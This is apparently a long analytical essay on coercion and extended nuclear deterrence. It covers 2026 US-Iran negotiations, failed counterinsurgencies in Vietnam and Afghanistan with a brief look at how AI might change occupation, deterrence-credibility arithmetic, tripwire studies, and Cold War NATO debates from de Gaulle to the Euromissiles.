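Iran's government survived the killing of many of its leaders, and by June Washington was negotiating with it. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the Strait of Hormuz would open, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Arab News' *First round of US-Iran talks concludes amid tensions over Hormuz and Lebanon* (2026) reports that the memorandum also extended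 a ceasefire by at least 60 days. The bombing may have helped get Iran to accept limits on its uranium, but Washington had to offer something in return.

The agreement soon ran into trouble. During talks in Switzerland that month, Iran announced that it had closed the strait again, and Trump repeated his threats to resume attacks (The Straits Times, *US-Iran talks continue amid Hormuz closure and Trump threats*, 2026). The two governments still disagreed about nuclear inspections (Haley Bull, *Mixed messages*, 2026). They exchanged attacks and then agreed to stop (RFE/RL, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*). Another round of talks ended in Doha on July 1 without progress on the nuclear issues. Iran wanted other countries to recognize its control of the strait and planned to charge ships tolls from mid-August (The Straits Times, *US, Iran talks conclude in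 Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

The severity of the demands may explain part of the difference. The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that coercion of weak states often fails because the coercer demands too much for the threat it makes. Rodríguez could share oil revenue and remain in power. Iran's leaders could reasonably fear that giving up both their nuclear program and their hold on the strait would leave them with nothing to bargain with in the next crisis. Iran is also much larger and can disrupt the world's oil supply. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. But American forces found the leaders they were looking for in both countries. The main obstacle in Iran was that the surviving officials kept the state running and would not accept American terms, and better targeting software would not have changed that.

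### Ruling a population: Vietnam and Afghanistan

Governing a hostile population is harder than dealing with a government that has agreed to cooperate. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States tried only to keep friendly governments in power against armed opponents, rather than rule directly, and it failed in both countries despite an enormous technical advantage.

During the Vietnam War, the American military built an early version of an automated battlefield. From the late 1960s, aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply the war in the South. The sensors picked up sounds and vibrations and sent signals to a computer center in Thailand, which helped direct bombers to the trucks. Supplies still got through, and the North mounted a large offensive with tanks in 1972. The United States had more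 than 540,000 troops in South Vietnam at the peak in 1969. The last combat troops left in 1973, and the South Vietnamese government fell two years later.

In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost Kabul and their main stronghold, Kandahar, within about two months of the first American airstrikes in October 2001. But they rebuilt their forces, partly from bases in Pakistan, while the United States spent nearly 20 years supporting a new government. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban took Kabul almost without a fight. Many government soldiers had surrendered or gone home, some after local leaders made deals with the Taliban. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a study published by Marine Corps University, uses the war to argue that factors such as readiness and foreign intervention explain outcomes better than abstract measures of power.

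AI could remove some of the causes of these failures, including a shortage of people. American counterinsurgency doctrine recommended at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents, or 600,000 for a country of 30 million. Sensors and armed robots could guard roads and bases, and software could translate conversations, so an occupier might need far fewer troops. The occupier could also watch more of the population by using AI to match faces, phone records and movements that analysts in Vietnam or Afghanistan had no time to examine.

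Robots would also reduce the occupier's casualties, and with them the pressure at home to leave. More than 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, and the losses helped turn the public against it. Lower losses can give an occupier more time, but they do not make local people cooperate. Fewer than 30 American service members died in Afghanistan in each year from 2015 to 2020, yet the Taliban gained ground and the Afghan government later fell.

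Legitimacy, the belief that a government has a right to rule, is much harder to automate. The Afghan government paid salaries for soldiers who existed only on paper, and commanders pocketed the money. Software can find false names on a payroll, but someone in authority has to want them removed. A drone also can't make villagers trust a court or persuade a conscript that the government is worth dying for.

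Surveillance and fear can sometimes take the place of consent. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has suppressed resistance among Uyghurs with mass detention, cameras, phone searches and software that flags suspects. But China already governed the region and had large numbers of police and officials there. A foreign occupier would have to bring in its own police and officials or recruit them locally, and local recruits can pass information to the resistance.

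How much cooperation an occupier needs also depends on what it wants. It needs little to drive people out of a border region and keep the land, or to fence off a mine and work it with machines. If robots could one day run factories, farms and police forces, a conqueror would have less use for the inhabitants' labor and would lose less if they refused to work. That would weaken an old limit on conquest and leave the population in greater danger.

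### What the target can do

A non-nuclear state can make itself harder to disable by spreading out what an attacker would need to destroy. In 1966, American aircraft destroyed most of North Vietnam's large fuel depots. The government had already moved much of its fuel into drums and small tanks around the countryside, and its trucks kept running. An attacker with better surveillance would find more of these small stores, but would have to keep finding and hitting them. Dispersal works less well against an invasion, because scattered units take longer to gather and a government cannot hide its capital.

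Civilians can resist by refusing to work. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923 to collect unpaid reparations, miners and railway workers stopped cooperating, and the French had to bring in their own railwaymen. The German government printed money to support the strikers, which worsened a ruinous inflation. After about eight months, the government called off the campaign. The occupiers left in 1925, after an international agreement on reparations. The strike made the occupation more expensive, but it may have hurt Germany more than France.

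Some states can also harm countries far beyond their borders, as Iran did by closing the strait. Most have no such chokepoint, so their best chance may be to find another backer. A rival of the AI leader could supply chips, models and drones, and a neighbor could shelter fighters, as Pakistan did for the Taliban. North Vietnam received Soviet air-defense missiles and Chinese engineering troops. American leaders never ordered an invasion of the North, partly because they feared China would send its army, as it had in Korea in 1950.

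## Why a nuclear promise to an ally is hard to believe

North Vietnam's backers protected it partly by making the United States fear that an invasion would bring in the Chinese army. A nuclear guarantee relies on the same kind of fear, but a nuclear war could destroy the protector too. If the attacker can hit the protector's cities, keeping the promise may do the protector more harm than losing the ally would.

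The United States ran into this problem early in the Cold War. Its voters would not pay for an army the size of its World War II army, so the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear threats. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation," under which even minor aggression against an American ally could bring general nuclear war. As Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) describes, Schelling and others objected that carrying out the threat would be suicide, because the Soviet Union would retaliate, and that failing to carry it out would be surrender. If Soviet leaders expected the United States to prefer surrender, the threat would not stop them from attacking.

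### How credible a guarantee has to be

Some simple arithmetic shows why a doubtful promise can still deter. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the protector stood aside and lose L if the protector fought. Credibility, c, is the probability the attacker puts on the protector fighting. On average, attacking pays only if (1 − c)G is larger than cL, which is the same as

c < G / (G + L).

With invented values of G = 10 and L = 190, the threshold is 10/200, or 5 percent. An attacker who sees even a 6 percent chance that the protector will fight does better to stay at home. (Denis Healey, a British defense secretary of the 1960s, famously used the same figure for what it took to deter Moscow.)

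Now suppose the attack has happened and the protector has to decide. Keeping its promise is worth V, which covers the ally's independence and the protector's standing with its other allies. A nuclear war would cost it D. If fighting raises the probability of that war by r, the protector fights only if rD is smaller than V, or

r < V / D.

Suppose the guarantor values saving its ally at 20 points (V) and would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war (D). It will then accept an added risk of nuclear war of up to 2 percent to defend the ally. If the defense carries a 10 percent risk, the guarantor's expected loss is 100 points, which is more than the 20 points it would gain by saving the ally.

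To estimate c, the attacker has to guess whether the protector's condition will hold. It may not know how much the protector values the ally, or how dangerous the protector thinks the war would be. If it sees one chance in ten that the protector will judge the risk to be below 2 percent, c is 10 percent, which is enough to deter the attack. So a guarantee can work even when the protector would probably break it, but it fails when the attacker is nearly sure the protector would break it, however terrible the war would be.

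The model treats fighting as a single act, although a protector could send weapons, blockade the attacker or commit troops without using nuclear weapons. It leaves out the losses from a conventional war and the chance that the ally's own army would win. It also assumes that the attacker finds the status quo acceptable. A government that expects its position to collapse if it waits may attack even when the formula implies that the odds are too poor. An attacker can also take a small piece of territory, for which the protector's V is much lower than for the whole country.

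Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, separated two kinds of deterrence because of the decision a protector faces. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he used Type I for deterring a direct attack on the United States and Type II for deterring extreme provocations, such as an invasion of Western Europe. Type I mainly requires weapons that survive the attack, since a country that has lost its cities has little reason to hold back, while Type II requires a president to risk cities that have not been hit.

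Kahn asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to honor the commitment to Europe. Most said at first that fear of Soviet retaliation would never stop the United States from honoring it. After about 15 minutes of discussion, their answers generally fell between 10 million and 60 million, out of a population of about 180 million. This was an informal poll of people Kahn happened to talk to, but it suggests that the commitment had a limit that people recognized only when pressed.

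### Schelling's commitment devices

A protector that would choose to back down when the time came can change that choice in advance. Schelling described several ways to do this. A protector can sign treaties and make public promises, so that deserting one ally would damage its reputation with the rest. It can station a tripwire force, which is too small to stop an attack but placed so that an attacker would have to kill its troops. It can try to look irrational, or let a machine decide whether to retaliate.

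In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance." No sane leader would start a nuclear war over a distant province, but a leader might take steps that make such a war more likely. Once two armies are on alert and close together, an officer may misread an order, or a small battle may grow into a large one. Both sides run the risk, and either can end it by giving way.

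The earlier numbers show how this could work. Suppose the attacker would also lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war, leaving aside all other losses. If the protector's response to an attack creates a 1.5 percent risk of nuclear war, each side faces an expected loss of 15 points. The protector would accept that to save something worth 20, but the attacker would not accept it to gain 10. Any risk between 1 and 2 percent has the same effect. If the territory were worth 30 to the attacker, though, it would tolerate a risk of up to 3 percent, and the protector would have to give way first. The side willing to accept more risk prevails, which puts the protector at a disadvantage because the territory at stake is not its own.

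Reiter argues that governments almost never give up their freedom to stay out of a war in the ways Schelling described, because doing so could drag them into the wrong one. He finds that all alliances formed since 1945 contain language that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Under NATO's treaty, for instance, each member takes the action it "deems necessary." The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were killed, but according to Reiter it did not let a computer start a nuclear war. He also finds that states have not deliberately created a risk of accidental war to win a dispute, and that fear of such a war has almost never made the other side back down.

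This is a strong case against the idea that a protector can make its promise automatic, but a weaker one against the idea that such measures help a little. With a threshold of 5 percent, a little help may be enough. Reiter accepts that when leaders tie their hands, they do it just enough for the threat to work. We also know only in hindsight that accidental wars are rare, so leaders in a crisis could not count on it.

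### Damage limitation

Kahn wanted to make the promise more believable by making nuclear war less deadly for Americans. He favored fallout shelters, plans to evacuate cities, and forces that could destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they were launched. Missile defenses serve the same purpose. All of these measures reduce D in the protector's condition. If they cut D from 1,000 to 500, the risk the protector will accept doubles from 2 percent to 4 percent.

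One objection is that a president might be no more willing to fight a war that would kill 40 million Americans than one that would kill 80 million, because the loss would still be enormous. Another is that the enemy can add weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued in 1967 that if the United States built a heavy missile defense, the Soviet Union would expand its offensive forces enough to cancel the advantage.

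Damage limitation can also make war more likely. A country that expects a strike on its missiles has a reason to launch them early, so measures that lower the damage D may raise the risk r. Suppose the protector will accept at most a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, and its original plan for defending its ally carried a 1.5 percent risk. It then builds forces that halve D, which raises its limit to 4 percent, but these forces frighten the enemy so much that the risk rises to 5 percent. The risk now exceeds the limit, so the protector is less willing to fight than it was before.

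Supporters of damage limitation can reply that it only has to make the attacker less sure that the protector will stand aside, even if the protector would still suffer serious harm. The reply is fair when the guarantee's credibility is close to the level needed to deter the attacker. It is much weaker if the attacker can restore the damage it could inflict by building a few hundred more missiles.

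### Deterrence in past crises

Political scientists have tried to learn what makes guarantees work by comparing crises in which one state threatened another and a third stepped in to protect the target. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, tested their model on 54 such cases from 1900 to 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened state, and when the local military balance favored the defender. Neither a formal alliance nor the overall strategic balance was systematically associated with success. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, examined 58 cases and found that deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

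These findings suggest that a large arsenal and a signed treaty matter less than trade and nearby troops, but researchers dispute the cases. Fearon (2002) reports that Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises, almost 60 percent, while Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of the 58 as proper cases. To count a success, a researcher has to decide that one government seriously meant to attack and that another's threat stopped it. The records often do not settle either point. Some crises also end in a bargain. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and adds compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

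Selection bias is a deeper problem, because opponents rarely challenge guarantees that everyone believes, so those guarantees rarely enter the data. By the time a crisis breaks out, "general deterrence has failed," as Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) put it, and the defender is trying to stop an opponent that its standing commitments did not discourage.

In a hypothetical set of 100 guarantees, 80 are widely believed and 20 are widely doubted. Attackers challenge two of the believed ones and ten of the doubted ones, and half the challenges in each group end in an attack. Attackers therefore strike one in 80 of the states with a believed guarantee and one in four of those with a doubted one. But someone who studies only the 12 challenges will find a failure rate of 50 percent in both groups and wrongly conclude that a guarantee's reputation makes no difference.

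The same effect could hide the value of an alliance. A government that threatens a powerful state's ally has already taken the treaty into account, so it is probably either unusually determined or unusually sure that the powerful state will not fight. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) builds uncertainty about each side's resolve into a model of crises and tests it on Huth and Russett's 58 cases. Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006) uses a model of the attacker's and defender's decisions as its statistical model. It finds that alliances and nuclear weapons influenced those decisions, as did the balance of forces, arms transfers and trade. The early finding that treaties make no difference is therefore weak evidence against nuclear guarantees.

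### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

A protector can also try to prove its commitment by stationing nuclear weapons in the ally's country. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) ask whether this adds anything to a public promise. They distinguish signals that tie hands from signals that sink costs. An alliance ties hands because the protector will suffer later if it breaks its word. Stationing weapons abroad sinks costs because the protector pays for the bases and takes on the political trouble whether or not war comes.

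Fuhrmann and Sechser studied how often states became targets of military disputes from 1950 to 2000. They included years of peace, which avoids part of the selection problem. States allied with a nuclear power faced fewer attacks, but stationing nuclear weapons on their territory brought no further reduction. In an article about the results, they wrote that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was "particularly weak."

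This makes sense if an attacker doubts that the president would use nuclear weapons, because a bomb in Germany needs the same presidential order as a missile in North Dakota. But the United States may have sent weapons to the allies it thought were in most danger. Those countries might otherwise have been attacked more often than other allies, so an equal rate of attack could mean that the weapons helped. The study is stronger evidence that alliances deter attacks than that any particular country could safely give up the weapons it hosts.

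### Tripwire forces

West Berlin is the classic example of a tripwire. The city was deep inside East Germany, and its Western garrison of about 12,000 troops could not have held it against the Soviet army. Schelling asked what those troops could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to stay out, and that this was why the Soviets did not attack.

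Reiter and Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that there was probably no Soviet attack on West Berlin to deter. Soviet and East German records show that Moscow wanted to stop East Germans from leaving and to win recognition for the East German state. Soviet officials did not discuss invading West Berlin, even as a contingency. This undercuts Berlin as proof that tripwires work, but it doesn't prove that they fail. Soviet leaders would also have had no reason to discuss an invasion if they took it for granted that it would mean war with the United States.

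Reiter and Poast have better evidence from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000 and put the South Korean army at 60,000, and Stalin turned him down. By September most of the Americans had left, and the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over in days. Stalin told Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses."

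The plan was a fait accompli, a seizure so quick that the other side has to accept it or start a larger war to undo it. Speed helps the attacker even if it expects the protector to fight, because a protector that arrives late can do less harm, which makes L smaller in the attacker's condition. If a quick victory cut L from 190 to 30, the threshold would rise from 5 percent to 25 percent, and a promise that had been credible enough to deter the attack would no longer be. Stalin misjudged the American response. The United States sent a large army, which drove the North Koreans out of the South and then invaded the North.

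Reiter and Poast also look at Belgium in 1914. Germany's generals expected Britain to enter the war, and their invasion plan assumed that British troops would eventually be in Belgium. They attacked anyway, because they thought the British would come too late to save Belgium or France. Reiter and Poast argue that a substantial British force already in the country would have changed Germany's plans, while a token one would not. Nobody can test whether this would have prevented the war, but the German plans show that a country may attack even when it expects its target's ally to fight.

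Both cases support the view that troops deter by being able to fight. But the cases can't fully separate the effect of fighting ability from that of credibility, because a government that sends 20,000 soldiers also seems to care more than one that sends 500. Reiter and Poast acknowledge that a large deployment may send this signal. The cases also provide little evidence about a protector that fears nuclear retaliation, because in 1950 the Soviet Union had only just tested its first bomb and had no reliable way to deliver one to an American city.

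### Would soldiers' deaths bring a country into war?

A tripwire depends on the belief that the public will demand a response when an enemy kills its soldiers. Americans have not always demanded one. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 sailors, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States pulled its troops out of Lebanon after the bombing of their barracks in Beirut in 1983, and out of Somalia after the battle of Mogadishu in 1993. But the troops in Lebanon and Somalia were peacekeepers, and no treaty ally was being invaded in either country.

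Survey experiments can test the idea more directly by describing an imaginary crisis and changing one detail for a random half of the respondents. In July 2024 the research organization NORC asked 2,000 members of the American public and 700 former policymakers about an attack by China, a nuclear power, on an American aircraft carrier near a treaty ally. According to an account posted by Eric Vandenbroeck, a narrow majority of 51 percent supported a counterstrike on Chinese forces even when no sailors died, and support rose only to 57 percent when 250 died.

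*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports a similar pattern from two experiments, in which attacks on troops stationed abroad raised support for escalation only modestly. The increase seemed to reflect a wish for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation. In the NORC survey, by contrast, only 36 percent of the public called revenge a very important factor, while 53 percent of those who supported a counterstrike after the deaths said force was needed to protect America's international reputation. However, people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they want revenge.

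Some research suggests that tripwires can be effective. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which Americans judged a president who threatened an invader and then backed down. They disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), argues that nationalism causes even a small force to commit the country that sent it. But deaths can also push opinion toward withdrawal. The policy group Defense Priorities commissioned a poll, *Do Americans want U.S. troops in the Middle East?* (2024), in which respondents said they would be more opposed to the American military presence in the region if troops were killed there.

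Treaties seem to raise public support for intervention at least as much as stationed troops do. Survey researchers quoted in a 2018 post on the political blog Hot Air found that stationing troops in the victim's country raised American support for intervention by about 3 percentage points, whether there were a few thousand or tens of thousands, while an alliance treaty raised it by about 5. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment in six countries in which an alliance also made people more willing to send their own forces. The effect was largest in Britain, followed by the United States, and smallest in India and Brazil.

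Outside experiments, the effect of a treaty is harder to isolate. In July 2025, 62 percent of Americans supported using US troops to defend Poland from a Russian attack, and 52 percent supported using them to defend South Korea from North Korea, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively*. Only 41 percent supported using them to defend Taiwan, which could reflect the lack of a US defense treaty or the prospect of war with China. The question was also about sending troops, whereas a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons might have only minutes and no poll on public support.

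## Cold War fears that America would not risk its cities for Europe

From the late 1950s until the end of the Cold War, West European governments worried that if the Soviet Union invaded Europe, an American president would save American cities by leaving Europe to fight alone. Strategists call this decoupling, the separation of an ally's security from its protector's, so that an enemy can attack one without having to fight the other.

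The fear arose because Western Europe relied on the United States to use nuclear weapons first. In 1952 NATO's members agreed to raise 96 divisions within about two years to face the larger Soviet army. They soon decided they could not afford them, and in December 1954 they approved plans that assumed NATO would use nuclear weapons early, even against a non-nuclear attack. This threat was fairly believable while few Soviet bombers could reach the United States. Then, in August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. A president who kept the promise to Europe would now invite retaliation against American cities that the war had not yet touched. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls the question of whether Americans would risk Chicago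 to save Hamburg, a West German port that the Soviet army might have seized quickly.

### What de Gaulle asked Kennedy

French President Charles de Gaulle raised the problem with President Kennedy, who visited Paris from May 31 to June 2, 1961. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), de Gaulle said that NATO had taken shape when the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons. He said that each superpower could now destroy the other, and that Washington would find it "extremely difficult" to decide to use nuclear weapons, especially against a purely conventional attack. He expected the United States to use them only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He thought the same was true of the Soviet Union, and would be true of France once it had a nuclear force.

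Kennedy replied that losing Europe's people and resources to an enemy would mean certain defeat for the United States. He said American troops were in Europe so that the Soviets would understand that an attack on the allies was "physically and automatically" an attack on America. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," but asked whether anyone could be certain. He wanted to know when the United States would use nuclear weapons, and added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

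In his released remarks to Kennedy about NATO, de Gaulle questioned whether America would risk its cities for Europe. Popular accounts often have him asking whether Kennedy would trade New York for Paris, but the released remarks name neither city. He may have used the phrase in one of the five passages the government has withheld, at an earlier meeting about Berlin, or on another occasion. Time's *The Presidency* reported that de Gaulle did most of the talking at the Berlin meeting and urged Kennedy to hold firm.

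De Gaulle exaggerated when he called the two superpowers more or less equal. In 1961 the United States had roughly nine times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) from the closing session, he argued that neither side's total was important "since each can kill the other and either could kill Europe." Serious doubt about the guarantee therefore began years before the Soviet arsenal caught up.

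### The French force and McNamara's reply

France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960. The French strategist Pierre Gallois argued that a small arsenal could deter a much larger power if the damage it could do outweighed the value of conquering its owner. France therefore needed only enough weapons left after a Soviet attack to destroy several Soviet cities. Soviet leaders would believe the threat because France's own survival would be at stake.

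Another French general, André Beaufre, argued that an additional center of decision would make an attacker's calculations harder. Suppose Moscow saw a 4 percent chance that the United States would fight for West Germany and a separate 3 percent chance that France would. The chance that at least one of them would fight is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 7 percent. If deterrence requires 5 percent, as in the earlier example, the two promises are enough only in combination. This calculation overstates the French contribution, because a war with France would have done the Soviet Union much less damage than a war with the United States. It also assumes that the two decisions were independent, which they might not have been.

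De Gaulle had political reasons too. He told Kennedy that the French would not obey a state that was not responsible for defending them, and he partly blamed a recent generals' revolt on the loss of a national defense. *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967) describes his earlier proposal, in September 1958, for a three-power organization of the United States, Britain and France. A more believable American promise would not have satisfied his wish for equal rank.

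Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the American answer in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. He called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent." If nuclear war came, he wanted the alliance to strike military targets first and hold back weapons that could destroy Soviet cities, so that Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare Western cities. A French attack on Moscow would ruin that plan, so McNamara wanted one government to control all the weapons. He also thought that an enemy could destroy a small force on the ground, and that using one against a superpower would be suicidal.

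McNamara's argument was stronger for an attack on France's neighbors than for one on France itself, since a government facing conquest has less to lose by retaliating. Kennedy had made this point in Paris, saying that if the French doubted that America would use the bomb for them, the Germans could doubt that France would use it for Germany. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. Geography gives France a greater interest than America in Germany's defense, but France would still have had to risk Paris. De Gaulle also opposed a German bomb, which left West Germany dependent on the kind of foreign promise he would not rely on for France.

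The United States considered helping the French nuclear program as well as discouraging it. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, written in August, Ball (1963) argued to Kennedy that assistance would be against American interests. France built its force anyway and put its first nuclear bombers into service in 1964. In 1974, NATO's members, including the United States, declared that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrent, but the declaration did not settle whether France would use its weapons to defend anyone else.

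### Troops, shared missiles and flexible response

The United States kept roughly 300,000 troops in Europe for much of the Cold War. They strengthened a conventional defense that was otherwise too weak and served as a tripwire. Keeping them there sent dollars abroad, and many senators thought rich Europeans should defend themselves. In 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed cutting the force by half, and the Senate defeated the proposal 61 to 36. West German governments found the troops reassuring enough to buy large amounts of American military equipment to offset the cost, but every proposal to bring soldiers home revived their fear of decoupling.

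By the late 1960s, the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. Many were shells and short-range missiles meant to stop an advancing army, and commanders would have been under pressure to use them before the enemy overran them. This made nuclear escalation more likely, but much of the destruction would have been in Germany, so an ally might believe that the Americans would use these weapons and still not want them to. In a 1955 NATO exercise called Carte Blanche, aircraft simulated dropping more than 300 nuclear bombs, mostly on German soil. The organizers estimated that 1.7 million Germans would have died, not counting deaths from fallout. De Gaulle told Kennedy that a war with such weapons might lay waste to Western and Central Europe while Russia and the United States remained unscathed. He also doubted that anyone could stop after the first nuclear shot.

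The Multilateral Force was an American plan to give allies a share in a nuclear fleet. The version Washington promoted from 1963 had 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles, with crews from several countries. The Americans hoped that West Germany would then feel less need for its own bomb. A trial on an American destroyer showed that sailors from different navies could run a ship together. But Washington kept a veto over firing the missiles, so the plan did not remove the doubt about whether an American president would use them. De Gaulle had raised this objection in 1961, when he told Kennedy that Polaris missiles assigned to NATO would change nothing fundamental for Europe because they would remain under American control.

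In December 1962, Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms like those he had just agreed with Britain. De Gaulle told his ministers that France "cannot in the future renounce its effort," according to a Paris-Match account that Time quoted, and he publicly rejected the offer in January 1963. West Germany remained interested in the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, but Britain disliked it. The Soviet Union objected to any German role in nuclear weapons, which complicated talks on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pushing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and it was abandoned soon afterward.

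Flexible response was meant to replace the choice between surrender and all-out nuclear war with a series of steps. NATO would first try to defend itself at the level of the attack. If that failed, it could escalate deliberately, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons, and a general nuclear attack would remain the last resort. Kennedy's administration began pushing for stronger conventional forces in 1961. McNamara's analysts argued that conventional defense was less hopeless than NATO had assumed, because many of the 175 divisions usually credited to the Soviet army were small or undermanned.

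The deterrence formula shows why the allies disagreed about this strategy. In the earlier example, the attacker could gain 10 points or lose 190, so a nuclear threat needed 5 percent credibility, and one with only 4 percent would fail. Suppose NATO promises a conventional defense instead, and the attacker sees a 60 percent chance that the Americans will take part. If the attacker expects to lose 40 points in that war, the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20 percent, and deterrence works. If it expects to lose only 5, the threshold rises to 67 percent and deterrence fails, even though the promise is far more believable than the nuclear threat. American officials emphasized the gain in credibility. Many Europeans feared that the Soviets would consider the likely losses from a conventional war small enough to risk, and that the war would leave Europe in ruins whoever won.

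Kennedy told de Gaulle that raising the threshold for nuclear use would give Washington better control over its weapons without reducing its commitment. Some American companies and battalions already had nuclear arms, and he worried that a local clash over Berlin could trigger their use. His advisers disagreed about whether they could control escalation. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963* recounts that Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin. He feared that limited use would tempt Moscow to launch a much larger strike.

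NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, after France had left its integrated military command. The strategy did not specify when the alliance would move from conventional to nuclear weapons. This ambiguity let the Americans hope for a long conventional defense and the Germans hope for early nuclear use that would end the war quickly, so both could accept it. De Gaulle's question about the moment of decision remained unanswered. The allies paid for part of the conventional buildup, but never enough to do without the nuclear threat.

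The Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO created in December 1966, dealt with a different complaint, that allies could die in a nuclear war without having had any say in how to fight it. Kennedy had warned in Paris that countries such as Turkey and Germany should not feel voiceless. In the new group, their defense ministers could discuss targets, new weapons and guidelines for first use. The arrangement required little and lasted. It gave West Germany a role that Moscow could tolerate more easily than a shared fleet, and Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The group gave allies influence, but it did less to prove that the United States would fight, because it could not make the president fire a weapon or stop him from firing one.

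### Strategic parity and the Euromissiles

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had large forces that could survive an attack and still destroy the United States. A 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers on both sides. Haig (1976), speaking as NATO's military commander, accepted the description "rough equivalence" but warned that Soviet weapons were still improving. A new Soviet submarine missile had a range of 4,200 nautical miles, enough to reach all of North America from the Bering Sea. The United States could no longer hope that striking first would greatly reduce the damage it suffered in a nuclear war over Europe.

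In a London lecture on October 28, 1977, West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt said that SALT neutralized the superpowers' strategic forces and so made Soviet advantages in other weapons more important in Europe (Schmidt 1977). He wanted the two sides to remove those imbalances alongside the strategic talks. Schmidt discussed arms control only briefly and did not ask for new American missiles, though people later treated the lecture as the start of the campaign for them.

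The SS-20, which the Soviet Union had begun deploying the year before, made the imbalance easy to see. It carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe, but not most of the United States. It was also mobile, and it was more accurate and faster to launch than the missiles it replaced. Those older missiles had been able to hit European cities since around 1960, but the United States no longer had a clear strategic advantage to offset the threat.

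Allied confidence in Washington weakened further in 1978, when President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill tank crews with radiation. He had pressed West Germany to support it, and Schmidt had taken the political risk of doing so. In September 1979 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, publicly voiced de Gaulle's suspicion of 1961 when he told a conference in Brussels that Europeans should stop asking for "strategic assurances that we cannot possibly mean." He admitted that he had given such assurances himself. Kissinger was arguing for stronger forces in Europe and for weapons that could attack Soviet missiles, not for abandoning the allies.

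NATO responded on December 12, 1979, with the dual-track decision. It would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, while the United States would offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. NATO planned to place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Its planners wanted enough missiles to be useful but too few to match the SS-20s, because a complete nuclear balance within Europe might suggest that Europe could fight a nuclear war without America's strategic forces.

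Supporters thought the missiles would tie America's defense to Europe's. An invading army would have to destroy or capture them, and a president might fire them before that happened. The missiles could hit Soviet territory, and Soviet officials said Moscow would answer such a strike by attacking the United States. Opponents thought the missiles' range and location could instead help America keep a nuclear war away from its own territory. A president could attack the Soviet Union from Germany without using any missile based in America, and might hope that Moscow would retaliate only against Germany. In October 1981 President Reagan said he could imagine an exchange of battlefield nuclear weapons that did not lead to all-out war between the superpowers, which seemed to many Europeans to confirm their fear.

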